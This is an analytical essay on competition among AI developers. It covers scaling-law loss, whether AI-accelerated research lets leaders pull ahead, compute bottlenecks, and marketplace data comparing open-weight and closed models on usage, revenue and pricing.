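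OpenAI measured these losses on its own program code, so they cannot be compared directly with the 1.7 in the scaling law. As a rough guide, though, the gap of 0.09 that remains in year ten of the MIT result is about as large as the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Pachocki also expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the unknown minimum. If he is right, two developers' losses could converge while the difference in their models' abilities stayed the same or grew.

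It is uncertain how much of the new ability came from the lower loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that everything about the models was improving at the same time. He reads OpenAI's graph as showing that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. He attributes most of the progress in that period to reasoning and other second-stage training.

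The original argument mainly falls short by leaving out second-stage training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this kind of loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, because developers measure it before that stage. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures come from ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

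| OpenAI model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Two developers could therefore have equal losses and very different models. The rise of 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured after reasoning models arrived compares with only six points a year for models without reasoning.

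Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their analysis applies to AI models that learn from more than human text. A model that imitates human text has a limited amount to learn, but one that practises on new problems or on text written by other models may acquire skills that human text does not contain. They have the same doubt about direct competition, where each side looks for situations that the other has not mastered, and a developer with much more compute might keep extending its lead.

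Reinforcement learning does not automatically favour the richest developer, though. ITHome reports that, according to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. In the MIT equations, the leader's raw training compute grows fivefold a year, which would have brought it to about 2 × 10²⁶ operations by 2026. Anthropic reached the top of the public rankings with smaller training runs, so a follower may not need to match the largest runs. It would still need the experiments, training problems and skill behind Anthropic's results.

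### Spending more on each answer

A developer can also improve results by using more compute to answer each question. One simple method is to let the model try repeatedly and have a program pick out a correct answer. If each try has an independent 10% chance of success, ten tries succeed 65% of the time and 100 tries almost always succeed. A developer that can afford 100 tries therefore has a large advantage over one that can afford ten. If both budgets grow tenfold, to 1,000 and 100 tries, both developers almost always succeed and the advantage almost vanishes.

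Real questions vary in difficulty, so success rises more gradually than this, but it still has an upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues report that extra compute per answer has also brought sharply diminishing returns in board games and on METR's long tasks. Gundlach and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, assuming that doubling the compute for either training or answering makes up for halving the other.

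These results concern the quality of a single answer. A company with ten times as many chips can also run ten times as many copies of its model and do more work, even if each copy is no better than a rival's. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how the income from that extra work would grow and what happens when the leader has more compute for both training and answering.

### How long is the long run?

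Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the timing with METR's data. They assume that the length of tasks frontier models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles every seven months. They also assume that cheap models start level with GPT-4 in March 2023 and then follow the same path at 55% of the speed. The figures below follow from their equations, which they describe as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

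| | March 2028 | March 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Task the frontier model finishes half the time | 37 hours | about 14,000 hours |
| Task the cheap model finishes half the time | 2.6 hours | 67 hours |
| Gap in success rate on four-hour tasks | 47 points | 8 points |
| Largest gap on tasks of any length | 52 points, on ten-hour tasks | 82 points, on 980-hour tasks |

The cheap model nearly catches up on four-hour tasks by 2033. But by then the leader is doing tasks that would take a person years, and the largest gap in success rates has grown from 52 points to 82. The tasks on which money matters most keep getting longer, even though any given task eventually becomes cheap to do.

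AI has already progressed faster than in the illustration. On the seven-month trend, the frontier would have been at about three hours in February 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours that month. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what it could measure. Open-weight models are also far ahead of the cheap model in the illustration, because their developers have spent more and learned from the leaders.

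The leader's spending cannot keep growing at the assumed rate either. By 2037, year 20 of the original model, a single training run would cost about $114 trillion, roughly the world's annual output. If the leader's budget stopped growing while chips and algorithms kept improving for everyone, the ratio between the two developers' effective compute would stay the same. The gap in loss would keep closing. On a score that rises with log C, the gap would stop widening but not close, and the cheaper developer would stay a fixed number of months behind.

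## Can the leaders pull away by using AI to build better AI?

A developer with less money stays a fixed number of months behind the leader only if its methods improve as fast as the leader's. The leader's methods may start to improve faster once AI models do much of the research, because the leader has the best models and the most chips to run them on. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for AI helping to build better AI, which then helps to build the next version.

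### How a lead could feed itself

A laboratory that finishes a new model can give it to its own researchers before anyone else has it. The model writes code, runs experiments and analyses results, so the researchers find improvements sooner. They build these improvements into the next model, which is even more useful for research. A rival with a weaker model gets less help from each copy it runs, and one with fewer chips can run fewer copies. The leader's research therefore speeds up more than the rival's, and its lead grows even if the ratio between their budgets stays the same.

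*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models this loop. Better algorithms affect the pace of further improvement directly, because past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find. They also produce more capable AI, which does more of the research. If A is the quality of the algorithms and ε is the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when A rises by 1%, then

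growth rate of A ∝ A^(ε − 1)

With ε at 1.2, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 15%, so progress keeps accelerating. With ε at 0.5, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 29%, so progress slows unless the laboratory adds people or chips. A lead can grow even without runaway progress, as long as the leader's research speeds up more than the follower's.

### A four-month lag when the leader doubles its pace

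The frontier has been rising by about 14 ECI points a year. At that pace, a follower four months behind trails by

14 × (4 ÷ 12) ≈ 4.7 points

Suppose the leader's pace then doubles to 28 points a year. The table shows the gap in points and the lag in months, which both depend on what the follower does.

| Follower's pace | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 14 points a year | 18.7 points, 8 months | 32.7 points, 14 months |
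| Rises to 21 at once | 11.7 points, 5 months | 18.7 points, 8 months |
| Doubles to 28 four months after the leader's | 9.3 points, 4 months | 9.3 points, 4 months |
| Doubles to 28 at once | 4.7 points, 2 months | 4.7 points, 2 months |

If the follower does not speed up, the gap after one year is larger than the 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 on Anthropic's version of the index. If the follower speeds up four months after the leader, it stays four months behind, but those four months now represent twice as much progress.

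When the leader speeds up, the lag in months does not grow at first. For four months, a follower at the old pace is still passing levels that the leader reached before it sped up, so the lag stays at four months, even though the gap in points doubles over that time. After that, the lag grows by half a month every month.

### How much work AI does in the laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. Their estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

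Some of the improvement may come from the choice of tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may now be giving the agents different work. If researchers have learned which tasks suit the agents, the success rate will rise even with the same model.

A success rate is also a poor guide to overall speed. If agents do half of a project instantly and people do the other half at their usual pace, the project is only twice as fast. OpenAI expects that hard-to-automate tasks could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

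OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If a team's output were proportional to its compute, the first answer would mean that agents multiply output by about 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.7). The same reasoning gives about 1.7 for staff. The answers probably imply lower multiples than these, because a team that loses compute can drop its least useful experiments first. The answers are also guesses, and METR (2026), reviewing an earlier survey at Anthropic, pointed out that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

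In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. If Claude had taken over 26% of a fixed workload without adding any time, research would be about 35% faster (1 ÷ 0.74). The real effect could be smaller, because some of what Claude leads may be extra work that nobody would have paid a person to do. It could also be larger, because Claude helps with the projects that people lead.

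thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027. But so far people have supplied most of the important ideas, at least at OpenAI. The researchers there who work on second-stage training credited people with every main idea they named behind the company's two latest leading models. Those who work on first-stage training said they had developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with an agent.

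### Can models choose good experiments?

Poorly chosen experiments waste computing power as well as time. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for all of them. A run ended after 40 hours on an H100 chip or 120 hours of real time. The human benchmark was the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts.

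Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts with 2.3 times less computing, so it would need about 17 chip-hours where an expert needed 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be slight. The leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores have not sped up in the same way and still double about every 14.6 months. Efficiency gains would help a laboratory short of chips more than one that cares only about the best final result.

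These experiments were tiny by the standards of frontier labs, and Sherburn had already chosen the problems. Choosing what to work on may be harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

### Is progress itself speeding up?

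METR has the most direct public evidence on the speed of progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

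On METR's main measure, Anthropic's version of ECI, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It gives little weight to informal polls in which staff said the newest model made them up to 12 times faster. Even if staff write code that much faster, they still have to wait for experiments and colleagues.

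The doubling warrants caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

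The acceleration looks smaller beyond Anthropic. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 times instead of 1.9. That could mean Anthropic is pulling away, but METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. OpenAI's internal version of ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only 17% faster than Epoch AI's 14 points a year.

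Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate progress on real work. He points to OpenAI's data on the length of real research tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. Between June and October, this length grew much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts predicted. His comparison makes it less likely that a doubling on the index means a doubling in useful research ability, but it does not refute METR's estimate, which covers only well-defined tasks at a different company.

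### Would a shortage of chips stop the loop?

Even a million AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. The effect of this limit depends on how far better thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for research output is

output = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

L is research labour, human or AI, and K is compute for experiments. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K. The table shows the factor by which output rises if labour grows but compute stays fixed.

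| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 |

At 0.5, output can never quite double, however many AI researchers a laboratory runs. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated σ for frontier AI research using two models and got opposite answers. In the baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ is close to zero. The data on research compute and wages are too limited to settle which model is right. The answer depends mainly on whether small experiments can show what will work in a large AI model. The Transformer's growing advantage at larger scales suggests that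 some of the most valuable ideas need large tests.

METR found no sign at Anthropic that a shortage of experiment compute, training compute or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and has little confidence in the finding. OpenAI's data don't settle the question either, because the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August after the company had been adding both agents and chips. Models that choose experiments better could also ease the shortage, since cutting the computing needed for a result by a factor of 2.3 is like having 2.3 times as many chips for that kind of experiment.

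People can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets experiments aside and models when AI can replace human researchers. In the model, better technology gets more AI research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks depend on one another, so extra copies of an AI system add little while people remain the slowest part of the process. This favours the laboratory with the most capable system, because a follower can run thousands of copies of a cheaper system, but the copies still can't do tasks beyond that system's ability.

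A compute bottleneck could prevent runaway progress, but it would hardly help poorer developers, which have fewer chips for experiments. In Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, compute is the only limit on the pace of progress, according to The Decoder. The richest developers would then have an even clearer advantage, because a developer with fewer chips could no longer make up for the shortage with better researchers.

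### Why followers might speed up too

Rivals may learn of the leader's discoveries, a risk that led Anthropic to keep quiet about what was speeding up its research. If AI finds many more improvements each month, rivals will also have more to copy, unless the leader keeps the improvements to itself.

Followers can also automate their research with open-weight models. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was only four points behind Claude Opus 5, then the leader, on the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. A follower with such a model may get much of the help that the leader got a few months earlier. This resembles the case in the worked example where the follower doubles its pace four months late.

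Running the agents costs a lot, though. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October at list prices. For a laboratory with 500 researchers, that would come to

500 × $2,400 × 365 = $438 million a year

That is about three-quarters of MiniMax's research and development spending, at its rate in the first half of 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro's list price per token is a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's, so the same number of tokens could cost a follower closer to $110 million. Cheap models make automation affordable for followers, but the leader can still run more and better agents.

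Diminishing returns would reduce that advantage, because when many researchers work in parallel, some duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this by making the pace of progress proportional to research output raised to the power λ. If λ were 0.5, a laboratory with ten times the research output would progress only about 3.2 times as fast (10^0.5). METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but its evidence covers only progress so far.

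A leader may also choose to slow down. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning after a July incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar appeal in September, while METR was still measuring how much Anthropic had sped up.

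### What a runaway lead would look like in the data

The worked example can be roughly checked against estimates of the actual lag. If the leader's pace doubled in October 2025 and open-weight developers, then four months behind, kept to their old pace, the lag would have been seven and a half months in September 2026 and nine months in December. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months for September, and Raschka estimates three for December. If these estimates are right, either open-weight developers sped up too or much of the leaders' acceleration is in models they have not released.

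The second explanation is plausible. thezvi notes that public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, and little other change in pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are added. The comparison of 17 benchmarks also fits a growing lead better, because it shows longer lags on private tests and a widening gap.

More convincing evidence would be a gap in points that keeps widening over several releases from both sides, on the same private tests and on a measure without a ceiling. Outsiders would also need to test the leader's internal models, because it uses those to speed up its research.

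If one company were using AI to build better AI faster than everyone else, it should pull ahead of its rich rivals as well as the cheap ones. There was no sign of this in July, when Claude Opus 5 was only two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index. In November, on a rebuilt version of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by three points.

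## Which models do customers use and pay for?

Claude Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra earns Anthropic money only if customers notice the difference and pay for it. Commercial success can be measured in at least three ways, and different companies can lead on each. Volume is the amount of work a model does, usually counted in tokens or requests. Revenue is what customers pay for that work. Profit is revenue minus all the developer's expenses, including computing and staff.

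### A discount that most customers ignored

In 2025 the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that from May to September, closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and took nearly 96% of the revenue. A million tokens cost $1.86 on average from a closed model and $0.23 from an open one, about 87% less. Yet open models averaged 89.6% of closed models' performance on benchmarks and usually caught up with a new closed model within 13 weeks.

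Nagle and Yue then looked for customers who were using a closed model when an open one was cheaper and better on the benchmarks. If these customers had all switched, spending would have fallen by more than 70% and average performance would have risen by more than 14%. In a world market of about $35 billion, that would save $24.8 billion a year. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) gives a range of $20 billion to $48 billion for the saving.

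The estimate extrapolates from about 1% of global spending to the whole market, and it leaves out the cost of switching. It also depends heavily on the size of the market. The $35 billion figure comes from the investment firm Menlo Ventures. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a narrower estimate from the same firm, which found that businesses' spending on direct access to models had reached $8.4 billion by mid-2025. Seventy percent of that would be only $5.9 billion.

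Nagle suggests that customers stayed with closed models because they had built their software around how one model behaved, trusted a familiar supplier or did not know how good the latest open models were. Developers of closed models could also offer contractual assurances. Some customers feared that an open model would expose their data. Nagle calls this a misconception, because a company can run an open model on its own machines.

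Closed models may also have been better in ways that benchmarks miss. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 87% less than closed models with the same benchmark score, and they offer two possible explanations, unmeasured quality and customers' distrust of open models. Open-weight models have tended to do worse on private tests than on public ones, so some of the $24.8 billion probably paid for real quality.

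Customers of these marketplaces readily change models. None of OpenRouter's ten most used models in December 2025 existed that February. On a similar marketplace run by the software company Vercel, use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of its launch, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026). But Demirer and colleagues found that each new model in Anthropic's Sonnet family drew its users mainly from older Sonnets and very few from rival developers' models. Those users may have stayed with Anthropic out of habit or because they prefer its models, and usage data alone can't distinguish the two.

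### Open-weight models take over the traffic

Open-weight models had about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens at the end of 2025. By late September 2026, they had about 60% of the tokens but only 26% of the spending, according to *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* by Walker (2026), OpenRouter's head of insights.

Chinese developers averaged 11% of OpenRouter's traffic in 2025 and have had more than 30% every week since early February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. The South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo reported that Chinese models received about 48% of requests in the week of 5 to 11 October, compared with 40.3% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combined. DeepSeek alone had 24.5%.

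The lead in tokens looked far larger. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, gave Chinese models 86.74 trillion tokens that week and American models 18.97 trillion. But the total was 172 trillion, so these figures leave out 66 trillion tokens, or 39%. OpenRouter says on its rankings page that its chart of top models names only the nine most used and groups the rest as "Others". The newspaper's comparison therefore seems to cover only those nine and to miss any developer whose customers are spread over many less-used models.

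According to OpenRouter's own figures for the week beginning 19 October, the five Chinese developers it lists received 45.7% of requests, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together received 44.1%. Another 8.3% went to developers too small to be listed, some of them probably Chinese. Google received about a fifth of all requests, but none of its models was among the ten that processed the most tokens.

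Token counts also depend on how customers use a model. Software agents now generate about 131 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter, compared with about 18 trillion for people. An agent resends its long instructions and history at every step, and the model's host usually charges much less for this repeated text. Some of the volume earns nothing, because two of the ten most used models that October week were free versions, one from MiniMax and one from Nvidia.

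Vercel's marketplace shows the same split between volume and spending. The figures for June and July come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. Those for August come from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and those for September from an investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *AI’s 80% Reversal*. The last column compares the average price of a token from a closed model with that of a token from an open-weight one. For OpenRouter in 2025, for example, it is

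(96 ÷ 80) ÷ (4 ÷ 20) = 6

| Marketplace and period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Closed price ÷ open-weight price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 20% | 4% | 6 |
| OpenRouter, September 2026 | 60% | 26% | 4 |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% | about 10 or more |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 9% | 6 |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | 8 |
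| Vercel, September 2026 | 71% | 23% | 8 |

These ratios are rough, since the average prices in Nagle and Yue's study give a ratio of eight for 2025 instead of six. But in September 2026, customers on both marketplaces still paid several times as much for tokens from closed models as for tokens from open ones.

The closed developers lost market share, but their revenue from OpenRouter still grew because total spending there rose so fast. OpenRouter processed about half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025, at an average of $0.77 per million, and 164 trillion a week in late September 2026, at $0.14. Weekly spending therefore rose from about $385,000 to $23 million. Closed models accounted for 74% of the later figure. That share, $17 million, is 44 times what customers spent each week on all models in January 2025.

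### What the marketplaces leave out

Anthropic's revenue averaged about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter of 2026. Spending on all developers' models through OpenRouter came to less than 2% of that. OpenRouter counts only the traffic that passes through it, which excludes developers' own services, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines (Yicai Global, *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, 2026).

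These omissions lower the totals for both open-weight and closed models. The marketplace data excludes companies that run Qwen on their own servers, as well as the many companies that buy directly from OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI's own service for developers averaged 8.6 trillion tokens a day, while OpenRouter handled about one trillion, according to a16z's *State of AI*. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users that month, and the marketplace data includes none of their conversations.

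OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Many are young companies that build apps, and Nagle points out that people come to the site because they want to switch between models. These customers are probably quicker than most businesses to try a cheap model.

The leaders look stronger in surveys of large companies. The venture capital firm a16z surveyed companies' chief information officers for *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, published around the start of 2026. Of the companies surveyed, 78% regularly used OpenAI's models and 44% regularly used Anthropic's. OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models. These results predate most of the rise in the use of open-weight models.

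Figures from June suggest that a minority of customers drove that rise. About one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was running an open-weight model in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), although these models were already processing 29% of all tokens on Vercel. Some customers have switched completely, including the start-up Lindy, which moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. Its chief executive says this saves millions of dollars.

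Large companies are watching their AI costs too. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* reports that Amazon, Cisco, Uber, Walmart and Meta have capped employees' use of AI or pushed them towards cheaper models. But lower prices don't always reduce total spending. In Walker's data, large organisations on OpenRouter paid about 53% less per token than a year earlier, but their spending rose 2.4-fold because they used 5.1 times as many tokens.

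Developers who want to modify a model have moved further towards Chinese ones. South Korean accounts published 1,845 models on Hugging Face between January and August 2026, and 49.3% of them were adaptations of Chinese models, up from 1.2% in 2023, according to a study by the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea reported in Global Times (2026). Most of these adaptations were based on Alibaba's Qwen family. This greatly increases Chinese developers' influence but doesn't directly increase their revenue.

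### Who earns the money

Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which cites the company's filing to sell shares to the public. More than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least $1 million over the previous year, and about 250 of them had each brought in at least $10 million.

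Anthropic's profits are much less secure. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its net loss for the first nine months was about $104 billion, but most of that came from changes in the accounting value of financial instruments. In the third quarter, 85% of revenue was left after the direct costs of sales, and more than 40% after computing and other infrastructure costs, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*. Serving customers is therefore profitable, but research and competition for more computing capacity use up the money.

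In August 2025, OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than $13 billion and Anthropic's was more than $5 billion, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic στοχεύει σχεδόν να τριπλασιάσει τα ετήσια έσοδά της το 2026* (2025). OpenAI expected to reach $20 billion by the end of that year. The comparison is now badly out of date because Anthropic's quarterly revenue has grown about twelvefold in a year, and it doesn't include OpenAI's profit. OpenAI has been gaining on OpenRouter, where Anthropic's share of customer spending on the two companies' models fell from about 80% at the start of 2026 to close to half by September.

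DeepSeek leads OpenRouter by volume but has far less revenue than Anthropic. It reportedly took in roughly $74 million in the first seven months of 2026, a hundredth of what it wanted to raise from investors. Anthropic takes in that much about every ten hours at its third-quarter pace.

The way companies sell open-weight models explains much of this difference. Many hosts can offer the same model, so they compete on price. Demirer and colleagues counted 14 open-weight models with at least ten hosts each. Most closed models had only one host, usually the developer, which can therefore charge well above the cost of computing. Walker reports that companies based in the United States serve 44% of the tokens on Chinese-built models, so the payment for using a Chinese model can go to an American host.

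### Which tasks need a better model

Demirer and colleagues compared customers' uses of OpenRouter with the ability of the models they chose. They measured ability with an early version of the Artificial Analysis index, on a scale from 0 to 1. In November and early December 2025, the best model available scored above 0.7.

| Task | Average score of the models customers used |
|---|---|
| Programming | 0.51 |
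| Science | 0.47 |
| Trivia | 0.37 |
| Translation | 0.32 |

Programmers chose the most capable models and soon switched to each new one. For translation and role-play, in which a model plays a character in a story or conversation, people mostly used much weaker models. A programming agent may need to get hundreds of steps right, and one error can ruin the result, whereas a slightly clumsy translation is usually still useful.

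Even for programming, the average score of the models used was well below the best available, so many programmers also accepted cheaper models. Across all tasks, 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. OpenRouter's customers might be unusually thrifty, but Demirer and colleagues found that demand was not concentrated on frontier models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service either, which has more established companies among its customers.

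A model's ability does not fully explain what customers will pay for it. Customers who used models for search engine optimisation (writing web pages that rank well in search results) paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, the most of any group, while translation customers paid $0.17. Some customers may pay more because the work is worth more to them, or because they haven't looked for a cheaper model.

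By August 2026, customers were using Chinese models for work well beyond the simplest tasks, but these models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories, according to *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026). One entrepreneur told Liu that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, running on a local server, was as good as Claude for around 70% of his daily work. A customer like him can send most jobs to the cheap model and still pay Anthropic for the rest.

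### The cost of a finished task

The price of a token is a poor guide to the price of a result. The Rockbridge study found that Chinese models' output tokens cost about one thirty-fourth as much as those of top-tier models. Over a full benchmark run, though, the Chinese models were only about four times cheaper. If output tokens were the whole cost, the Chinese models must have used

34 ÷ 4 = 8.5

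times as many of them. In practice, charges for input and repeated text may explain part of the difference.

Counting the cost of failures narrows the gap further. In Walker's example, a request costs $1.00 and succeeds 80% of the time, so each success costs $1.25. The table applies the same reasoning to two imaginary models whose prices differ 34-fold. The success rates are invented, as is the $5 of staff time to notice and deal with each failure.

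| | Expensive model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $34 | $1 |
| Tokens per attempt | 100,000 | 850,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $3.40 | $0.85 |
| Success rate | 90% | 50% |
| Cost per success | $3.78 | $1.70 |
| Cost per success, with $5 of staff time per failure | $4.33 | $6.70 |

The cheap model's advantage falls from 34-fold to fourfold and then to 2.2-fold. If each failure costs more than about $2.34 of somebody's time, the expensive model is the better buy. If a program can check the answers, as it often can in data extraction, failures cost almost nothing and the cheap model is by far the better buy. A lower price doesn't help if the cheap model can't do the task at all.

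List prices can also overstate what customers pay. For three popular open-weight models, Walker found that customers paid 43% to 89% less than the list price, largely because of discounts on repeated text. The host with the lowest list price was often not the cheapest to use.

### The price cuts of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its small models, by 80% and the price of the larger GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for Claude Sonnet 5. Liu attributes these decisions to pressure from Chinese developers. That is plausible, because at the time the Chinese model GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens and Sonnet 5 cost $10. But OpenAI and Anthropic were also competing with each other, and the cost of providing a given level of ability was falling anyway. DeepSeek, however, significantly raised the prices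 of its newest flagship models that month.

A price cut pays for itself only if customers use much more. After an 80% cut, OpenAI has to sell five times as many Luna tokens to earn the same revenue, and the extra tokens take computing power to produce. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when one host lowers its price for a model by 1%, use of the model on that host soon rises by slightly more than 1%. Some of that increase comes from customers switching from other hosts, so total use probably responds less when all hosts cut prices together. If so, a price war would reduce total spending in the short run. Over a year or more, new uses for AI have outweighed this effect so far.

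Anthropic has little room for a general price cut. If its average price had been 20% lower in the third quarter, with the same sales volume and costs, its revenue would have been $3.4 billion lower and its operating loss about $4 billion instead of $567 million. Anthropic would still have been far larger than any Chinese rival. By forcing price cuts, cheap models can therefore make the leaders much less profitable, and less able to pay for the next generation of models, without taking most of their customers.

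The leaders can also keep customers by selling cheaper models themselves. Many disk-drive makers, by contrast, were slow to sell smaller drives when those appeared. Between July and August, the share of all spending on Vercel's marketplace that went to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fell from 13.2% to 4.9%, and nine out of ten teams that had used it cut back. More of them moved to Claude Opus 5, at roughly half the price per token, than to any other model. Anthropic earned less per token from the teams that moved to Opus 5, but it still received 64% of all spending on the marketplace in August.

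Some customers will still pay more for the best models. GPT-6 Astra cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol when it reached Vercel's marketplace on 3 September, yet two days later it accounted for a third of all spending on OpenAI's models. Over roughly the next two weeks, Astra and Sol together accounted for 27% of OpenAI's tokens there but 71% of its revenue.

An AI investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* expects open models eventually to handle 95% of companies' queries, leaving perhaps 5% for OpenAI or Anthropic. If those percentages applied to tokens, and closed models' tokens cost four to ten times as much as open models', closed developers would receive 17% to 34% of the spending. In September, they received about three-quarters on both marketplaces. Their future share could be higher than this estimate, because the hardest queries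 are likely to be long agent tasks that use far more tokens than ordinary questions.

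## Is AI more like nuclear weapons or more like drones?

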